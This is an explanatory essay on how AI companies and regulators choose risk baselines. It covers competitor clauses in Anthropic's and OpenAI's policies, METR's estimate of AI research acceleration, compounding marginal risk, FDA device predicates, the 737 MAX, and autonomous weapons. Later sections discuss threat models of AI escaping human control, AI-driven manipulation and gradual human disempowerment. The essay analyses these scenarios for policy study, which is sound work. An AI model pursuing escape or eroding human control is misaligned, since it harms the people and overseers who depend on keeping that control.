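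Anthropic has moved further toward letting competitors' behaviour affect its own restrictions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy, in 2023, defined the safeguards required at each level of capability and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could do so whenever a rival passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the next rewrite of the policy, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its main commitments if others did not make similar ones.

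In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. But it no longer commits unilaterally to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen.

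The company has replaced its permission to lower safeguards with promises that depend on its competitors. The promise to match a competitor's better safeguard applies whatever the models can do, but the promises to delay concern only "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
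- If all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These promises to delay leave a gap, because one careless competitor can release Anthropic from both. Suppose that Anthropic and three rivals all have highly capable models, and that two of the rivals have strong safeguards while the third has weak ones. Neither promise applies, since Anthropic is not in the lead and not all of its competitors are careful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but this statement of intent leaves the decision with the company.

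The new policy is stricter about disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and it promises to acknowledge a significant risk even if its own models add little to the total. If it thinks the industry as a whole poses a high risk and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain how its models compare with competitors', how much the comparison mattered, what benefits it expects and what it has done to warn the public. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at the company, must approve the decision along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Readers of these reports can therefore see when the company has switched baselines, which was one of Alaga and Chen's main requests.

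### Competitor clauses

OpenAI still has a competitor clause, which it added in April 2025. The clause lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones. To use it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

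OpenAI's reason is that its own safeguards can achieve less when a rival's model is unprotected. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its earlier clause, saying that its own models would add little risk. Williams and colleagues suspect that cost also matters, although no framework mentions it.

To use such a clause correctly, a company has to get three judgements right:

1. The rival's model has passed the capability threshold. Companies find this hard to establish even for their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a rival's model they may have to rely on published test scores, which can be incomplete, hard to compare or flattering.
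2. The rival's safeguards are weaker. A company may keep its safeguards secret, and an outsider who tries the model will not see all of them. Different methods can also give equal protection.
3. Lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. The company needs to decide how large an increase is "meaningful", and then work out which safeguards it can relax without exceeding it.

A company with an independent 80% chance of getting each judgement right would get all three right only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If it underestimates a rival's model, it keeps its safeguards and loses some money, but if it overestimates the model or overlooks the rival's protections, it lowers its own safeguards without justification. Competitive pressure makes the second error more tempting, and Williams and colleagues warn that companies may also overrate their own safeguards. None of the frameworks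 they examined explains how the company would carry out the three steps.

### When total risk would stay the same

Even with perfect information, the argument for lowering safeguards works only if people who want to misuse one developer's model would have misused the rival's anyway. Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for this to be true.

Criminals can get help from a rival's model only if they know that it exists and what it can do. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. Forty of them know about an obscure model that will give it, and the other 60 ask a famous chatbot, which refuses. If the famous chatbot's developer lowers its safeguards to match the obscure model's, the number of people who get help rises from 40 to 100.

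Switching also has to be easy. Moving from one chatbot to another is usually easy, but running an open-weight model may require expensive hardware and some technical skill. People who already use the developer's own model for other things don't face these obstacles.

Finally, the two models must be no more useful together than either is alone. Williams and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. An attacker with full access to one model might still gain from a second, for example by planning with one and writing code with the other. Williams and colleagues rate the conditions on awareness and switching as merely questionable.

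The conditions are most likely to hold for a skilled group that follows AI closely and can already download a capable model. In that case, a developer's safeguards may achieve little, and OpenAI's reasoning is sound. The argument is much weaker for impulsive or unskilled people, whom a chatbot's refusal is most likely to stop.

Accidents are different because the victims are not looking for a harmful model. Suppose that dangerous health advice from an unprotected chatbot seriously injures one user in a million. A rival's unprotected chatbot with 20 million users then causes 20 injuries. If a developer with 300 million users drops its protections in response, it causes 300 more. The total depends on how many people use unprotected models, so the existence of one such model is no reason to release another. OpenAI's clause covers only the severe risks that its framework tracks, so this objection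 applies less to it than to a clause that covered every kind of harm.

The argument also fails for autonomy risks, such as a model escaping human control. If each of two risky models has a 1% chance of causing such an event, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%

so the second model almost doubles the risk. The increase would be smaller if both models would fail in the same circumstances. It could be larger if escaped models exchanged code or made each other's behaviour worse, as Williams and colleagues fear.

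A company that uses a competitor clause may also weaken its position in court. A company that recognised a risk, installed safeguards and then removed them can hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Choosing a period for the speed of AI research

For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is a rate of progress, so a developer has to choose a period over which to measure it. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also twice as fast as the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. The doubling must also plausibly be due in large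 part to automation, and look likely to lead to further acceleration.

In the February 2026 version, as quoted in Anthropic (2026), the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". By July, the company had replaced those dates with the fastest period of progress before AI helped much.

The choice of baseline period can determine whether progress counts as having doubled. Suppose a developer's score on a broad test of ability rose by 10 points a year until the end of 2023 and by 15 a year from March 2024 to October 2025, with a rate of 22 in the last few months of that period. If the score is now rising by 28 a year, progress is 2.8 times as fast as in the earliest period, but only 1.9 times as fast as in the middle one and 1.3 times as fast as just before October 2025, so only the earliest period gives a doubling. Anthropic's rule prevents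 the company from reaching the threshold by picking a slow early period, or avoiding it by picking a recent one in which AI was already doing much of the work.

But somebody has to decide when AI's help became significant, and a seemingly small difference in that judgement can determine whether progress passes the threshold. If AI had already made progress 10% faster between March 2024 and October 2025, the rate without it would have been 13.6 points a year instead of 15. Current progress would then be 2.05 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which is above the threshold.

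METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used March 2024 to October 2025 as its reference period when it assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026. After eleven weeks with the company's internal data, its staff concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had in that period. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's index of combined benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

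Other writers described the period differently. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was working about twice as fast as "a year ago", and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the latest year with the year before. These descriptions agree with METR's only if the pace was fairly steady until October 2025. The choice of models also matters, because the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at the released models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

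A faster rate of progress could have causes other than automated research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit later. If so, the industry has had a single speedup that reached different companies at different times, and a baseline that ends in October 2025 would make Anthropic's speedup look like the start of automated research.

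Analysts can partly test this by fitting trends of different shapes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* includes a single straight line, several curves that steepen over time, and separate lines for models with and without reasoning. If separate lines fit best, much of the apparent acceleration reflects a change from one kind of model to another. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check it. The public evidence is therefore stronger for the doubling than for its cause.

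A developer also has to decide what should double. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it means overall progress. Its example is a baseline year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9² = 81. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 81 / 3 = 27-fold, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra adds that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and computing power for experiments stays on trend, tripling the rate of progress requires about 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten as the easy discoveries run out, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If the threshold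 were a doubling of researchers' productivity, the company would have crossed it long ago.

In July Anthropic also ruled out comparing the rate of progress with what it would have been without AI. If a chip shortage would have halved the rate but AI doubled it back to its old level, AI's contribution would not count toward the threshold, even though it was large. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect self-reinforcing progress, and steady progress gives little sign of that.

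In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Given METR's wide uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful, and a company that waits for clear evidence of a factor of 2 may not get it until well after the threshold has been crossed.

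Anthropic's rule partly allows for this, because the threshold applies if the company observes a doubling or expects one. Cotra reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that the company had already crossed it. The same threshold determines when the company's promises to delay can apply and when it must have outsiders review a heavily redacted risk report.

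### Baselines in the EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable general models. The code lets a developer do less testing, and in particular skip independent outside evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must not score higher on relevant quick tests or differ in any known way that would increase the risk. The developer must also know the reference model well, including its design and safeguards, and have no good reason to think that the reference model's risk is unacceptable.

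This relative test depends on an absolute one. The developer could not normally use the rival's closed model from the earlier example, with its 24% success rate, as the reference, because the developer would not know enough about it. In practice, most developers will compare a new model with one of their own.

The Code is more lenient about security against theft. A developer need not follow the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The substitution argument is strongest here, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether a developer may also cite a competitor to justify weakening its safeguards against misuse and accidents.

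California's SB 53 includes a baseline in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition excludes information that a model provides if the public can already get it in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook or an ordinary web page as the existing source, but not a rival's chatbot. This sets a pre-AI baseline for information, which will not loosen as chatbots improve.

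The exclusion may also loosen if someone publishes a chatbot's answer on a web page, because a developer could argue that the page is a source other than a foundation model. Much also depends on how "substantially similar form" is interpreted. A model that collects scattered facts from fifty papers and turns them into a working plan arguably provides something that the papers do not. The exclusion applies only to information, so a developer cannot use it to excuse a model that carries out a cyberattack itself.

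New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely. The amended Act applies from January 2027 and contains the same exclusion for information that is already public.

Neither state tells developers which baseline to use for their capability thresholds. SB 53 holds developers to their own frameworks, so a developer whose framework includes a competitor clause could presumably use it without breaking the law. However, OpenAI and Anthropic deal with their legal duties in documents separate from their better-known voluntary policies, so readers who want to know which baseline a regulator can enforce have to check both.

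## Whether small permitted increases add up to a large risk

Many rules from developers and lawmakers compare a new model with those already available, so each release can raise the baseline for the next. A simple formula shows how fast risk could build up this way.

Suppose a rule lets each release raise the current risk by a fraction *d*, and the baseline then moves up to the new level. After *n* releases, the highest risk the rule allows is

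starting risk × (1 + *d*)ⁿ

If *d* is 5%, 20 releases can multiply the risk by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65. If ten developers each add 1% a month, the 120 increases in a year can multiply the risk by 1.01¹²⁰, or about 3.3, although nobody added more than 1% at a time. With a static baseline, the total risk can never exceed 1 + *d* times the starting risk, which is 1.05 times in the first case and 1.01 times in the second. That limit applies to all developers together, so one developer could use up the whole allowance, and somebody has to decide how to divide it.

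*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes a similar point and says that companies or regulators must settle on a stable level of tolerable risk before they can use marginal risk safely.

The formula gives the largest increase in risk that a rule permits, which may be much larger than the actual increase. If only five of the 20 releases used their full 5% and the others added nothing, the risk would grow by 28%.

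### Taking smaller steps

David Krueger argues that a developer can get any increase in risk approved by splitting it into smaller steps. Suppose a planned model would raise the risk by 50% and the rule allows 5%. The developer can instead release nine versions, each about 4.6% riskier than the last, and reach the same total increase. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule, since AI companies already release new versions every few months for commercial reasons. Small increases can also add up across companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) interprets Google DeepMind's framework as allowing the company to justify a release by how little risk it adds relative to competitors. Two companies with such a rule could take turns releasing models slightly riskier than the other's.

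Krueger mentions limiting the rate of increase instead of the size of each step, but has not seen anyone propose it. A limit of 5% a year would prevent the nine-version strategy, though the risk could still double in about 14 years. If ten developers were each allowed 5% a year, it could double in about 17 months.

Small increases are also hard to measure. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to reliably detect even a doubling of the odds of success, so a trial of that size could not distinguish a 5% increase from no increase or from a 15% increase. If developers estimated the increase from each release at 5% but it was really 8%, the risk after 20 releases would be 4.7 times the starting level instead of 2.65 times.

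### A small share of a large risk

Krueger also reasoned that, with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total, which would not make an unacceptable chance of human extinction acceptable. A commenter replied with a model in which one developer's share is far smaller. In the model, each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone. The first to build one determines the outcome, and there is a 10% chance that its system is safe.

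| Number of developers | Chance that somebody builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, roughly a thirtieth of the total of about 89%. Krueger accepted the correction and added a note to the post. Simple division overstates one developer's share if the others would probably cause the same disaster anyway, or if they all use similar technology and would fail for the same reason.

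But the total risk of catastrophe is still 89%. Each of the three developers can truthfully say that stopping would lower it by less than three percentage points, because the other two would probably build the system anyway. If all three stopped, the risk would fall by 89 points. Their individual shares add up to less than nine points, so about 80 points are missing from all three calculations. The 2.88 figure is right for a developer who cannot influence the others, but wrong for a government that could stop all three or for developers who could agree to stop together. The commenter acknowledges that the calculation ignores coordination and calls the scenario terrible.

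When the risks are small, Krueger's first estimate is nearly right. If each of ten developers has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 9.6%, and the tenth developer adds 0.9 percentage points, which is close to a tenth of the total.

### When the increases do not compound

The formula assumes that each increase multiplies the existing risk. This is reasonable if successive models help with different parts of an attack. Suppose an attack has two stages, each with a 10% chance of success, so 1% of attacks succeed. If one model doubles the chance at the first stage and the next model doubles it at the second, 4% succeed. But if both models help only with the first stage, the second model may add little. The risk may also have a ceiling. If poor laboratory skills keep success below 25% however good the advice is, a risk that started at 10% cannot grow more than 2.5-fold.

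Defences may also improve between releases. If they remove a fraction *r* of the risk each time, the risk changes by a factor of (1 + *d*)(1 − *r*) per release. The table shows the result for a 5% allowance.

| Baseline and defences | After 1 release | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving baseline, defences unchanged | 1.05 | 1.63 | 2.65 |
| Moving baseline, defences remove 3% each time | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.44 |
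| Moving baseline, defences remove 6% each time | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Static baseline | At most 1.05 | At most 1.05 | At most 1.05 |

The risk stops growing once defences remove about 4.8% of it with each release. The *International AI Safety Report* suggests that stronger defences and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. It is uncertain whether they will, and Guo and colleagues expect the opposite for cyberattacks in the short term.

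A moving baseline is stricter than a fixed one when defences improve quickly. If defenders halve the risk from 100 to 50, a developer with a moving baseline may raise it to 52.5. With a baseline fixed at the old level, developers may raise it to 105, which would cancel the whole improvement. A regulator who wants to keep such gains would have to lower the fixed baseline from time to time and never raise it.

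Another assumption is that new models replace old ones. If a company withdraws a model that causes 100 harms a year and its successor causes 105, the total rises by 5%. If both stay in use and have different users, the total is 205, even though the new model causes only 5% more harm than the old one. A company can withdraw a closed model, but it cannot recall downloaded copies of an open one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* therefore objects especially to judging an open model against the same developer's previous open release. Even the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm people could later do with those copies.

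Small permitted increases therefore do not add up to a large risk if defences keep pace, if the danger cannot grow very large, if developers seldom use their allowance, or if somebody tracks the total and can refuse the next increase. At present, this last safeguard is mostly missing for AI. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers tend to judge each risk separately in their frameworks, and often omit or only imply how they would decide whether the combined risk is acceptable.

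### Medical devices and their predicates

American regulators have used a moving baseline for decades. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most moderate-risk medical devices through a process called 510(k), in which the maker has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, the predicate determines the new device's regulatory class and what safety and effectiveness information the maker needs to provide. Once the FDA clears the new device, that device can serve as a predicate for the next.

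In principle, this process allows no increase in risk. According to *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, equivalence means that a device introduces no new safety hazards and works at least as well as its predicate. If every comparison were perfect, the last device in a chain would be no more dangerous than the first. But the FDA has not clearly defined terms such as "intended use", and over time it has cleared heavily altered and even novel devices as equivalent to established ones. A new device may also repeat the flaws of its predicate. By one estimate, about 4.3% of devices cite a predicate that has been recalled.

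These chains can be long. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the ancestry of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. Most cited only one predicate, but that predicate had predicates of its own. The median mesh had 33 ancestors and one had 165, and the average chain went back seven generations. These counts are too low because many records did not identify the predicates. If reviewers had missed a 5% increase in risk at each of seven generations, the last mesh would be 41% riskier than the first. The study did not measure risk, so it shows only that such drift is possible.

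A more revealing case is the mesh that surgeons implanted through the vagina to treat prolapse, in which pelvic organs slip out of place. The FDA had cleared such products as equivalent to earlier meshes, but in 2016 it began to require direct proof that they were safe and effective, including evidence that they worked better than surgery without mesh, the main alternative. In 2019 it ordered the remaining makers to stop selling them because the makers had not provided that evidence.

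Predicate chains for AI devices are newer and add generations faster. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 168 such devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Of these, 159 went through 510(k), and the other nine took a route for novel devices. The median predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years. At that pace, a chain would pass through four or five generations in a decade. More than a third of the predicates had no machine learning, so older automation served as the baseline for the AI devices that cited them. Of the 141 predicates, 137 had themselves gone through 510(k).

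Outsiders cannot easily check whether performance declines along these chains. Only 49 of the 168 public summaries included both the share of sick patients the device correctly identified and the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared.

Recalls are the nearest thing to a safety record, but we can learn more from them about missing evidence than about the baseline. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. Much of this threefold gap seems to come from other differences between the devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, Ren and colleagues estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a study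 and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlap almost entirely. Product type mattered more. Makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software and hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices.

The baseline and the lack of evidence are connected because comparison with a predicate often replaces a trial. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out that 510(k) does not require makers to test a device prospectively on people, so many AI devices reach the market with little or no clinical evaluation. The FDA could keep the predicate comparison and still require a trial. To find out how much harm the moving baseline does by itself, researchers would have to compare devices with equally good clinical evidence but predicate chains of different lengths.

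### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX 8 as a change to an aircraft type it first approved in 1967. The MAX was the fourth generation of 737 to use the original approval. Under American rules, changed parts of an aircraft generally have to meet current standards, but unchanged parts may meet older ones. A manufacturer can also ask for exceptions where an update would be impractical or add little to safety.

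The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that lowered the nose automatically by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees, and some key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The software relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated internally that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime.

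The comparison with the older 737 contributed to this because it gave Boeing a reason to present the differences as small. Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to switch without expensive simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An international panel of aviation regulators later recommended that authorities assess every change for its effect on the whole aircraft, not in isolation.

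Other causes would have been dangerous under any baseline. Boeing designed MCAS, a powerful system, so that one faulty sensor could trigger it, and expected pilots to respond faster than they did. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Regulators given the same information about an entirely new aircraft might have approved the same flaw. The previous generation of 737 was also approved as a change to the 1967 type, and it has one of the best safety records of any airliner.

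The 737 MAX is weak evidence that small permitted increases add up to a large risk, because most of the added risk came from one large increase that Boeing and the FAA treated as small. It is better evidence that assessors who look mainly at differences from an older system can miss how a new part interacts with the rest of the system.

### Harms that build up before a collapse

Risk can also build up without a visible increase in harm. Suppose a power grid has 20% spare capacity and can survive the sudden loss of a plant that supplies 10% of its power. Its operators install software that runs the grid more efficiently, and each upgrade reduces the spare capacity by one percentage point. The grid can still survive losing the plant after ten upgrades, but not after eleven. An assessor who counted blackouts would find no marginal harm from any of the first ten upgrades.

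*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies similar reasoning to society as a whole. It describes an "accumulative" route by which AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. On this route, many smaller harms weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Most writers instead imagine AI causing such a catastrophe through a single decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

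Her illustration is set in 2040. Manipulation by AI assistants, insecure household devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and violations of rights have each done damage for years. Faster trading algorithms have also made markets less stable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system in the story would have failed a test for existential risk.

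One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing the spread and economic effects of COVID-19. This explains how a collapse could reach every country, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. The argument is more convincing for a global catastrophe than for an existential one, and Kasirzadeh allows for that weaker reading.

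Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. People who see their society deteriorating would organise, strike, vote or rebel, and this could slow or reverse the decline. The criticism is fair but slightly overstated, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, although governments respond with more surveillance.

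Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to monitor each sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. Such monitoring would be useful even if the full scenario is unlikely. But nobody knows how much damage a society can take before it collapses, so the monitors would not know what level of damage should cause alarm.

### Gradual disempowerment

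*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that may not need a final shock. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments depend on citizens as taxpayers, officials, police and soldiers, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI does most of this work, people lose wages and bargaining power, and governments have less reason to listen to them. The paper compares this with states that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

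Each step can look like an improvement. A company lets AI choose its suppliers because the AI chooses better, and a rival that insists on human decisions falls behind. An assessor who judges only the marginal change would approve it, since the old process was worse. People already let algorithms make some choices in product recommendation, trading and logistics, much as air-defence crews have handed over parts of their work. An assessor who treats this as the baseline will not count the influence people have already given up as a loss.

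Trying to fix one system can also weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they now rely on a government that no longer needs them. In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous but lose influence over the economy and government. In the extreme outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot meet their basic needs.

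The process might begin well before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will first compete with people who use AI assistants. If these human-AI teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even while humans nominally do it.

Many critics doubt that this would disempower humanity as a whole. If AI systems faithfully serve their owners, people who own shares or land could live on the income, as pensioners do today, and use AI advisers to protect their interests. The result might be extreme inequality, but some people would still be in control. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) accepts that economic growth would make people cheap to support, but replies that property rights are only as reliable as whoever enforces them. Once people have no leverage,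 the enforcer must be an AI that cares about them or one with built-in limits, so the problem of making AI trustworthy remains. This is a good answer to critics who rely on property law alone, but not to those who assume that developers will have solved that problem. Their main concern is that a few people will control the AI.

Jedlička again objects that people would resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a "global and permanent" loss of control less likely. Kulveit and colleagues had considered resistance, but fear that governments with advanced AI could predict unrest and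 suppress it. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so history gives better reason to expect resistance to AI than to expect it to succeed.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. A government could then compare each year with a fixed starting point instead of the previous year. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting AI's ownership of assets, but say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

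## Whether homing munitions and air defences should set the rule for autonomous weapons

In the 1940s, engineers began to automate part of how weapons find their targets, which makes it hard to write a rule for autonomous weapons today. A treaty that banned every weapon able to find and hit a target without further human action would cover a drone that uses AI to hunt for soldiers. It would also cover the automatic guns that protect warships from missiles, and perhaps an ordinary heat-seeking missile. Diplomats could narrow the definition to exclude everything already in service, but a manufacturer could then present a new weapon as a version of an old one.

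In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) used existing weapons to decide what should count as an autonomous weapon. They reasoned that people who fear autonomous weapons mostly fear weapons that do not exist yet, so a definition that covers large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong. They noted that one campaign group's minimum standards for human control, applied strictly, would ban classes of weapons dating back to the catapult.

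This is a good argument about what the term should mean, but a weaker one about which weapons are acceptable, because it assumes that the old ones are. Scharre and Horowitz wrote that militaries had used these weapons for decades "without significant concerns", but by then air defence crews had shot down airliners and friendly aircraft by mistake.

### Who chooses the target

Scharre and Horowitz sort weapons by who chooses the specific target:

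- With a human "in the loop", a person chooses a particular target or group of targets and the weapon steers towards it. Homing munitions belong here. German submarine crews in the Second World War, for example, fired the Wren torpedo only at ships they had already found.
- With a human "on the loop", the weapon chooses targets while a person watches and can stop it. At least 30 countries had or were developing such defences in 2015. They include the American Aegis and Patriot systems, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, and the Dutch Goalkeeper gun.
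- With a human "out of the loop", the weapon chooses targets and nobody supervises it. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, which means that it circles over an area and looks for something to attack. It dives into any radar that meets its criteria.

The American HARM missile also homes in on radars, but Scharre and Horowitz place it in the first group. It flies up to 90 kilometres at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy can fly 500 kilometres at no more than 185 kilometres an hour, so it can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours, or 36 times as long. A pilot has to know where a radar is before firing a HARM, because the missile would otherwise fall to the ground without finding one, whereas a Harpy crew needs to know only that there may be radars in the area.

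The two weapons' sensors may be equally sophisticated. The weapons differ in how long and how widely they can search, and both search time and area can increase gradually. A future missile might fly for 20 minutes, long enough for a brief search. Scharre and Horowitz would ask whether the person who launched it had decided on a specific target. By that test, the same missile could be autonomous on one flight and not on the next, so an inspector could not classify it by taking it apart.

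### Which weapons the Pentagon exempts from senior review

The US Defense Department has used similar categories since 2012 in its Directive 3000.09, which sets the rules for autonomy in American weapons. Scharre led the group that drafted it. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, goes through the version of January 2023. Under that version, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. Four kinds of weapon do not need this review:

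- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Homing missiles count as semi-autonomous, including those that lock on after launch, if the crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against very fast or very numerous attacks. They may select objects, but not people.
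- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as electronic jamming.

The 2023 version defines a specific target group as a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, so a model of tank does not qualify. The Harpy, which attacks a class of radars without supervision, fits none of the exemptions, so an American equivalent would need the senior review.

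Exempt weapons must still go through testing and ordinary approval. The exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, not on the weapon's age, so a missile-defence gun that uses the latest machine learning can qualify as easily as one from 1980. Older air defences have in effect set the level of scrutiny for every later weapon that does the same job.

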